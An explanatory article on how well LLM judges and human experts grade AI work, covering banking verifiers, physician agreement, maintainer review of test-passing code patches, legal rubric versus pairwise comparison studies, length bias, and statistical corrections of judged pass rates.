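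### What opening the files adds

Dücker and colleagues first sorted 2,464 banking criteria by the kind of check each one needs. About 21% require recalculating a figure, for example, and 9% require tracing a value from one sheet or file to another. They drew three design principles from this exercise:

- The verifier should choose its own steps for each criterion, because two similar criteria may involve different files.
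- It should work in the same environment as the AI system, with the same software and data, because formulas and layout disappear when a file becomes plain text.
- It should accept written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as when accountants show a figure as negative.

Two bankers independently marked every criterion on 24 tasks, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. The researchers compared Gandalf with three existing verifiers on these labels and on a second set covering personal tasks such as sending messages and managing a calendar.

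| Verifier | What it inspects | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The original files, with tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the AI system's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, following a set procedure | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Gandalf's accuracy advantage over Archipelago on banking work depends heavily on the underlying model. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's F1 for detecting unmet criteria was 0.864, barely above Archipelago's 0.852, though Gandalf cost about a fifth as much to run. With GPT-5.4, the scores were 0.892 and 0.765. Handshake AI, where the researchers work, built Gandalf and both datasets, and has published only the banking dataset.

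The evidence for the individual principles is weaker. When Dücker and colleagues switched the written guidance and the specialised data tools on and off, F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881, and no configuration was clearly best. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also raised more false alarms. The researchers suggest that the data tools added little because many criteria already state the expected figure and the AI system had often saved the relevant data. The comparison with other verifiers also does not isolate the benefit of letting the agent choose its own steps, because the systems differ in several ways.

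Gandalf also remains less accurate than the bankers, who agreed with each other on 92.1% of criteria (kappa 0.82). If the bankers were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was wrong about 4% of the time, less than half Gandalf's rate. Even with access to the files, Gandalf was least accurate on visual presentation, where 16.1% of its verdicts were wrong, and on tracing values between files, where 15.4% were.

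### Judges that agree with physicians

Some of the most favourable evidence for LLM judges comes from medicine. Nagl reports that on 34 consensus criteria in HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians fell within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. This is encouraging, but a range is a lenient standard. If some physicians often disagree with their colleagues, a judge that disagrees with physicians just as often still falls within it.

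*ClinConsensus* reports a later test in which two separate groups of physicians, 90 in one and 45 in the other, graded answers from the same 11 AI models to 250 cases, producing 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups, so it agreed with physicians nearly as well as the groups agreed with each other. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.777 without special training and 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts.

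The trained judge's 0.826 doesn't show that it grades better than a physician. Each group's verdicts combine a shared reading of the criteria with that group's own habits and mistakes, so a judge that learns the shared reading can agree with both groups more than they agree with each other. The test answers came from models absent from the training data, but they apparently concerned the same 250 cases, so the judge may have learnt how physicians apply those particular criteria and might do worse on new ones.

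GPT-5.1 was also much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An answer earns no credit until it meets ten of its 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues set this threshold by having physicians write answers and other physicians grade them, but GPT-5.1 is the main judge of the AI models' answers. If it marks about 70% as many criteria met as a physician would, an answer that a physician would score at 13 gets about nine and earns no credit. The AI models therefore look worse against the threshold than they would if physicians had graded their answers too.

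How often the physicians agreed with each other depended on which model's answers they were grading, with agreement ranging from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. The answers that were difficult to grade were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician might infer the instruction while another required the answer to state it.

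### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

A test suite is equally strict no matter who runs it, but passing it may be weak evidence that a professional would accept the work. In METR's 2025 study of 18 programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's reviewers examined 15 of the model's patches and found none ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four needed better tests of their own, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the human-written tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

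Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They weren't told whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

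The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned minor problems. METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the human baseline |
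|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

METR published the two gaps, which together imply the approximate rates above them. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. The tests rarely failed valid patches. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

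The standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. The true gap is wider if they sometimes do, and narrower if they accepted some of the old human patches because they recognised them. A substantial gap remains in each of these cases.

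The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- *Code quality:* the code was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- *Damage elsewhere:* the patch broke other parts of the program.
- *Core function:* the patch didn't properly solve the problem.

The tests were not designed to measure code quality, so a patch can pass and still be rejected for it. The other two reasons for rejection concern whether the program works, which the tests were supposed to establish. Relying on passes alone can hide differences between models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches in the study (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

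METR does not conclude that AI systems cannot write acceptable patches. Each system had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, which could have affected their decisions in either direction, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

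The five models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed considerably. The study provides only weak evidence about how the gap changes over time. The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, for only the models that led the field at release.

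Newer research focuses more on reviewers' attitudes than on blind acceptance rates. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey published in October 2026, reviewers were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the project's automated checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, also found lower initial trust in AI-written changes, but the technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for AI and human changes.

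Rejections in live projects are a poor substitute for a blind review. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Maintainers closed most of them without comment, and closed some only because the code looked AI-generated or because they opposed AI contributions on principle. A benchmark that counted every rejection as a verdict on quality would partly measure how maintainers feel about AI.

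### Patches that human raters also dispute

An LLM judge run after the tests could catch some of the patches that maintainers would reject. Shi, Wei and colleagues tried this at Google with faults that automated tools had found in the company's code (*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, 2025).

To first measure how well people agreed, three of the study's researchers each wrote their own rubric for five faults and used it to grade the same 52 patches, all of which had passed the relevant test. The kappa between their verdicts was only 0.31. Changing the rubric affected the verdicts more than changing the person did. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 when one person graded the patches with two different rubrics, and between 0.53 and 0.84 when two people used the same rubric.

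For the main study, a model drafted a rubric for each fault and two engineers revised it. Three raters then independently marked 115 patches as valid or invalid and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the same rubrics. It disagreed with the consensus on 25 patches, and 22 of these were *false positives*, patches that it accepted and the raters rejected. Of the 22, 14 were patches on which the raters had initially disagreed. The published figures give the full breakdown:

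| | Raters unanimous | Raters initially split |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 81 | 34 |
| Invalid by consensus | 46 | 25 |
| Invalid patches that the judge accepted | 8 (17%) | 14 (56%) |
| Valid by consensus | 35 | 9 |
| Valid patches that the judge rejected | 2 | 1 |

Each of the three raters could answer only valid or invalid, so whenever they split, at least one had called the patch valid. In all 14 disputed false positives, the judge therefore gave the same verdict as at least one experienced engineer had before the discussion. Calling these "verifier errors" assumes that the view that prevailed in the discussion was correct.

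When human raters disagree, one of them may be wrong. In 15 of the 34 disputed cases, somebody had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. In nine, the raters differed over whether to accept a patch that also made unnecessary changes, and in eight the rubric was unclear. The other two disputes were about whether the code was correct. The judge's 25 disagreements with the consensus had similar causes. Ten came from overlooked requirements, nine from unnecessary changes and six from unclear rubrics. Only the ten oversights are clearly the judge's fault, and they make up about 9% of all the patches, compared with 22% for all 25 disagreements.

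Excusing every disputed case would hide the judge's strong bias towards acceptance. It accepted 22 of the 34 disputed patches, whereas the raters ended up accepting nine. Shi and colleagues propose a general rule that unnecessary changes make a patch invalid. The rule would settle many of the disputes, but it would also reject patches that some engineers would welcome, such as one that fixes the fault and also tidies a neighbouring line.

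The human revisions to the rubrics also raised the share of valid patches that the judge recognised from 66% to 93%. Some drafts had required the original programmer's solution, so engineers rewrote them to allow other correct fixes. A reader of the results would probably have blamed the judge for errors that the rubric's author had caused.

### Which reading a judge adopts

When a rubric can be read in several ways, different judges may all choose the same reading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* had 26 LLM judges and three human examiners grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The judges and examiners broadly agreed on 12. The other three answers raise the problem described earlier, because they reach the right conclusion without the decisive citation. Under the regulations, a right conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is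 unusable, 5 or 6 if acceptable, and 7 or 8 if good.

| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Across these three answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged in or near the range that Examiners B and C used, and three averaged between that range and Examiner A's scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced Examiner A's minority reading. The pattern held across large and small models from many companies.

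Some of the 22 are better described as compromising than as siding with the majority. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the first answer 5.5, which rates its reasoning as acceptable, while Examiner A considered it unusable and Examiners B and C considered it good. The sample is also tiny, with one exam question and one dissenting examiner, but it shows why agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.77 for three leading LLM judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners, so nearly all of the judges' apparent advantage came from having no dissenter like Examiner A.

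The paper attributes this to the usual way of choosing a judge, which is to pick the model that agrees best with a human panel. That method would filter out a judge that shared Examiner A's reading. But nobody had selected the 26 models for their agreement with these examiners, so the method can't explain this result, and it remains unknown why the models converged.

The same reading could easily spread to other benchmarks. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests AI systems on Thai law in 17 fields, includes the same grading regulations in its judge's instructions. A system that often reaches the right conclusion without the decisive citation would probably score well on this benchmark, although an examiner like A would fail those answers.

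As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so it used the ten-point scale almost as pass or fail. GPT-5.4 Mini often noted that an answer's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave it a high mark because the conclusion was correct. Examiner A might have been satisfied with its written comments, but their scores were at opposite extremes.

Automated judges can also notice the same qualities as professionals but weigh them differently. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 automated judges could predict which of two AI suggestions a developer had chosen. They used about 500 real choices in each of three settings: completing code as a programmer types, answering questions in a chat and editing code on request. Even counting only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever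 suggestion came first, the best judges were right 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out why, the researchers had a model record which suggestion in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity, robustness and explanation. They then estimated how strongly each quality predicted the developers' choices and the judges'. For code completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to following the required logic, and less to being explicit and easy to read. In chats, the judges favoured fuller explanations, while developers cared more about details specific to their problem. For edits, the judges again gave clarity less weight than developers did.

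These differences don't always mean the judge is wrong. A developer choosing between two suggestions in the middle of a task may prefer readable code without noticing a fault in its logic, which a benchmark of correctness should penalise. On 30 examples from each setting, even the majority view of human annotators matched the original developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time, so some of the gap between judges and developers reflects personal taste, or knowledge of the project that no outside grader had.

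## Scoring against a rubric or comparing two answers

The developers whose choices those judges tried to predict chose one of two suggestions without scoring either. Professionals can grade contract reviews and clinical notes in the same way, as GDPval's experts did. This *pairwise comparison* requires no list of criteria or weights. A lawyer who prefers System X to System Y has still decided that the critical clause outweighs six smaller findings, but her choice doesn't record that reason.

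### From choices to a ranking

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one of them a value. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* illustrates this with a game about eight shades of purple. Most players get fewer than half the answers right when they judge each shade alone, but get them all right when they compare shades. No More Marking sells comparative grading to schools, so it has a commercial interest in the method. Colour is also an easy case, because two shades rarely differ in the way two contract reviews can, with each better in some respects.

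Comparing two answers also removes the effect of how severely each reviewer scores. In the earlier example, Lawyer B gave every memo three points more than Lawyer A, so both lawyers would choose the same memo from any pair.

To turn choices into a ranking, researchers often use a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each competitor a strength, θ:

probability that A beats B = e<sup>θ(A)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>θ(A)</sup> + e<sup>θ(B)</sup>)

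Suppose lawyers prefer System A to System B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and System B to System C in 20 of another 30. The model fits these results if e<sup>θ</sup> is twice as large for A as for B, and twice as large for B as for C. By convention, the strengths θ add up to zero, so they are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and e<sup>θ</sup> is 2, 1 and 0.5. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80% of comparisons, even though nobody has compared them.

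This prediction assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If lawyers preferred A to B for its depth, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, all by the same margin, the model would give all three the same score.

Pooling the choices into one ranking can also produce a different order from the head-to-head results. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors of contract law chose between short answers to students' questions without knowing whether a colleague or one of two Google systems had written them. One system, NotebookLM, beat or tied with every professor in direct comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model still ranked one professor above it, probably because NotebookLM lost about 60% of its comparisons with the other system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one professor at least matched Gemini.

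### Lawyers grading both ways

Testing which method works better requires answers of known quality, so for *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues created the differences in quality themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks from Harvey, such as checking a services agreement for change-of-control terms. The prompt named six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

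The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level. Lawyers scored the answers against a rubric written by legal experts on one task, then compared the answers in pairs on the next, with no ties allowed, and continued to alternate. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
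|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A tie in rubric scores counts as half a judgement in favour of the higher level, so guessing would give 50% under either method. The 12.7-point gap in individual judgements has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points.

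The figures of 0.908 and 66.9% don't conflict, because they are calculated differently from the same choices. The 66.9% figure counts each choice separately, while the 0.908 correlation pools all the lawyers' choices on a task before checking the order. With only three levels, the correlation for a task is 1 if the pooled order is right and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. Random orders average zero.

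Lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If every lawyer independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would pick it about 93% of the time. The pooled results are close to this. They put good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%. A single lawyer comparing two memos should therefore be expected to pick the higher level only 66.9% of the time.

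Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. They put the three pairs of levels in the right order in only 53% to 60% of tasks. Adding graders cancels out individual mistakes, but it can't correct a fault they all share. If a rubric gives no credit for deeper analysis, every lawyer who applies it faithfully will miss the difference.

The lawyers' choices also matched the majority of other lawyers' choices for the same task and levels in 66.2% of cases. As with the bankers and their consensus, a majority is easier to match than an individual. Two individual lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time, about what one would expect if they shared only a general preference for the higher level (0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%). But they were usually looking at different versions of the answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often lawyers would agree on the same two memos.

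The time saved depends on how many systems are being ranked. Three memos need either three scores or three comparisons, but the 44 models in the Vals AI ranking would need 44 scores or 946 comparisons per task to cover every pair. A Bradley-Terry model can produce a ranking from fewer comparisons. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) cites a review that found 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work were enough for a reliability of 0.70. For 44 memos, that means 220 to 308 comparisons, since each comparison covers two memos, or 7 to 10 hours at the lawyers' pace. Scoring each memo once with the rubric would take about three and a half hours, although a single score might be less reliable.

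### LLM judges and the same answers

Yang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to eight LLM judges. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them, and some recovered it far more often than the lawyers did. The table shows five of the eight.

| Grader | Favoured the higher level by comparison | Favoured the higher level by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
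| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 89% isn't good evidence that it judges legal work better than a lawyer. The better answers were nearly always longer, so a program that chose the longer answer would have been right in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons.

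With the rubric, GPT-5.4 did worse than guessing because it deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more (3.0 against 1.9), so they finished slightly behind. Longer answers probably gave the judge more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average score was higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, instead of 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

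Comparing answers also brought the LLM judges' rankings closer to the lawyers'. The average correlation rose from 0.200 to 0.375 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.242 to 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's choices were easier to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings, so it may have matched the lawyers partly because both responded to how the answers looked.

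### How much of the preference was length

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer saw an excellent answer from a pair they had already judged, next to a lengthened version of the weaker answer. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the lengthened version had about 3,000. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs. When the weaker answer was longer, they chose the excellent one in 43.7%.

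A simple model splits the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between the two results, or 13.3 points, and Q is 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%. At equal length, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time.

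The model assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changes only its length. The second assumption is doubtful. If the extra thousand words contained useful analysis, lawyers had a good reason to prefer the longer answer and the 66% overstates any bias towards length, but if the extra words were padding that annoyed the lawyers, the figure understates the bias. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of comparison's lead over the rubric would remain if the answers were equally long.

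The results by experience also raise doubt about whether the intended order is a good measure of legal quality. If it were, the most experienced lawyers should have agreed with it most often. But the seven lawyers with at least 20 years of practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with three years or less did so in 74.6%. With so few lawyers in each group, this difference could be chance.

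Salinas and colleagues also found that longer answers won more often. Length was the only one of the seven text features they measured that had a significant positive link to winning. But the AI answers won more often than the seven features together predicted, which suggests that the professors also responded to content, or to some aspect of style that the researchers hadn't measured.

### Why the rubric scores barely differed

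The rubric was unlikely to recover the intended order because most criteria didn't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of these concerned completeness. A criterion that only checks whether a memo mentions an issue, such as the low cap on damages, gives a passing remark the same point as a full analysis. The rubrics may therefore have scored the memos correctly by their own standard while missing much of what the prompt varied.

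Nagl objects that nobody had tested these rubrics against graded answers, and that the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Systems X and Y differ in this way, and a rubric listing all ten issues in the contract would immediately show that Y missed the critical one.

Yang and colleagues addressed part of this objection in a further experiment. They generated answers with mixed profiles, such as excellent depth with intermediate precision, and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs. It favoured the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time when it compared the two directly and 45% when it scored them against a rubric, so the gap between the methods didn't depend on all six qualities moving together. But the differences in quality still came from prompts, and no lawyer graded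 the answers.

### Comparison in schools and law exams

Schools have used comparative judgement on a much larger scale. No More Marking has applied it to nearly three million pieces of writing since 2017. It first tested LLMs by having them mark against a rubric, but they sometimes made large, inexplicable errors, so it had them compare pieces instead. In their April 2026 article *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people agree on which piece of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, while an AI judge and a person agree 82% to 83% of the time. With 50% agreement expected by chance, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.65.

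Such high agreement may not carry over to professional work. Children's writing varies widely in quality, so many pairs are easy to judge, but the leading AI systems may produce contract reviews of similar quality. A quick reader could also overlook a critical clause in a contract, which isn't a risk with a story.

Christodoulou and Wheadon offer other evidence that the AI judges measure something meaningful. The AI judges' scores rise with age along the curve that earlier research would predict, and a pupil's results in successive assessments correlate about as well as they do when humans judge. But older children usually write more, so a judge that measured only length might pass both tests. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that an AI judge could in theory be measuring length, but they don't report an experiment that varies it.

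They also report that most of the large disagreements came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. That conclusion rests on Christodoulou's own review of the cases, and both authors work for the company that sells the system. The company recommends leaving 10% of comparisons to people, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice and a fault in the AI judges would show up.

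Egelandsdal and Færstad's study is closer to professional work. Nine examiners compared 107 Norwegian law exam papers that had already been graded in the ordinary way. The rankings were highly consistent, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 in the two courses. But only 42% of the tax law papers and 49% of the climate law papers received their original grade, though more than 90% in each course came within one grade of it. A single examiner had set most of the original grades, so errors in those grades may explain some of the mismatch.

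When the two methods differed, comparison tended to favour papers that were well organised and easy to read. One tax law paper rose from a C to an A under comparison. Two reviewers regraded it independently, without looking at either grade, and gave it a strong D and a weak C. They found its structure very clear but its legal reasoning superficial.

Speed probably contributed, since two of the five climate law examiners typically took 18 to 24 seconds per comparison. That is far too little time to read two papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words, even if they had seen some of them before. The tax law examiners had to write a brief reason for each choice, and their median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes. Their papers were also longer, so having to give reasons may explain only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also accept that their lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts such as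 judging by length.

### What a ranking leaves out

A rubric shows why a review lost points, whereas a comparison shows only which review a lawyer preferred. From the rubric, the company behind System Y could see that its system missed the change-of-control clause. A lawyer who thought the clause unimportant could challenge that one criterion, and the benchmark's designers could correct it and regrade every review. Nagl therefore considers comparison better suited to leaderboards than to exams, where German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade.

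A rubric's standard also stays the same when the competitors change. In the Bradley-Terry example, System B has a strength of 0. If System A withdraws, B's strength rises to 0.35, although its reviews haven't changed. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem by comparing every system with the same fixed piece of work.

A ranking also has no pass mark, so one system comes first even if every system misses the change-of-control clause. Salinas and colleagues dealt with this by letting the professors flag any answer as harmful to students, whether or not they preferred it. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the answers by other professors.

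In the Norwegian study, the course coordinators had to decide afterwards where each grade began, which took nearly ten hours for the tax law papers alone. Small changes to these boundaries had large effects. With the boundaries they chose, the share of tax law papers whose grade fell was 12.5 percentage points larger than the share whose grade rose. Moving every boundary two places in one direction widened that gap to 25 points, and moving them two places in the other direction made the share that rose 6.3 points larger than the share that fell.

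A judge can also use a rubric while comparing answers. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM grading on the four US law school exams mentioned earlier. Nagl reports the detailed results for 205 students' answers graded by GPT-5. GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without detailed guidance and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's detailed rubric. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time.

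This is compatible with *JudgmentBench* because the two studies tested different things. Yang and colleagues' LLM judges had a rubric only when they scored answers one at a time, whereas GPT-5 had the professor's rubric in both formats. The students' answers also varied naturally, and the target was the professor's own grade instead of an order set by a prompt. The US result suggests that once a judge knows a professor's standard, changing the format does little to improve its agreement with that professor.

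Other professors might have given different grades. In University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Eric Posner, who co-wrote the study, notes that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to one particular professor's approach. He thinks every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades".

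## What grader disagreement does to rankings and training rewards

Benchmarks usually report a pass rate for each AI system, averaged over many grades. Some grading errors only shrink the gap between two pass rates, while others rank the worse system higher.

Let p be the share of a system's reviews that deserve to pass. A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of good reviews that it passes, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of bad reviews that it fails. The reviews it passes therefore include most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

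observed pass rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, close to the values of about 0.93 and 0.81 for the verifier that Lau and colleagues tested on banking criteria. Suppose also that 60% of System M's reviews and 55% of System N's deserve to pass.

| | True pass rate | Judge makes the same errors on both | Specificity falls to 0.65 for System N only |
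|---|---|---|---|
| System M | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| System N | 55% | 58.5% | 65.25% |
| M's lead | +5 points | +3.5 points | −3.25 points |

When the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.7, so a true lead of 5 points is measured as 3.5. The smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, but a longer test makes up for that. A true 5-point lead becomes statistically significant at about 750 reviews per system with perfect grading and about 1,500 with this judge.

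In the last column, adding more reviews to the test would only make the wrong order look more certain. System N overtakes System M if the judge's specificity for N drops below about 0.72. A much less accurate judge, right only 70% of the time on both good and bad reviews from either system, would still put M ahead by 2 points. Errors that differ between systems therefore harm a ranking more than larger errors that affect all systems equally.

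A judge can produce the reversal in the table without favouring either system, because the two systems can fail in different ways. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong figures but only 40% of omissions, the kind of fault that Fox and colleagues found LLM judges miss most. If 80% of System M's bad reviews contain a wrong figure and 20% omit something important, the judge's specificity for M is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If System N's bad reviews are split evenly between the two faults, the same judge with the same instructions has a specificity of 0.65 for N, and this difference produces the reversal.

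AI judges may also miss the faults that are hardest for AI systems to avoid. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI systems it grades. Checking a 3D design, for example, can require opening the project and inspecting its geometry, which a judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software.

### Correcting the pass rate

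If the error rates are known, solving the formula for p recovers the true pass rate:

p = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For System M, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same steps for LLM judges. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers graded by both the judge and people.

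Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six models they studied, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But when they used a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to rank similar systems.

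The correction relies on three assumptions:

- The human verdicts in the calibration set are right.
- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the answers it grades later. The share of good answers can differ, though, and Lee and colleagues show that several rival corrections become biased when it does.
- The judge does better than chance. As J approaches zero, the formula divides by a very small number, so tiny errors in the estimated rates produce huge errors in the result.

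Even when all three hold, the correction needs many human grades. Suppose professionals grade 100 good and 100 bad reviews from each system, and the judge grades an unlimited number more. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then puts System M's pass rate at 60%, give or take 6.7 points, and its lead over System N at 5 points, give or take 9.6. Narrowing the margin on the lead to 5 points would take about 740 human grades per system, almost as many as comparing the systems without a judge.

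Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge estimates a pass rate more precisely than people grading answers directly with the same human effort. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and higher still for systems that nearly always pass or fail. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

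### Sharing one correction between systems

Estimating the error rates once and applying them to every system saves a lot of human grading. It also seems to make comparisons far more precise, because an error in the estimated rates shifts both systems' scores in the same direction. In the example, if the judge graded an unlimited number of reviews, 200 shared human grades would put System M's lead at 5 points, plus or minus 0.7.

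That precision is misleading if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose its specificity is 0.8 for M and 0.65 for N. Applying M's error rates to both divides the gap by 0.7, which increases N's false lead from 3.25 points to 4.6.

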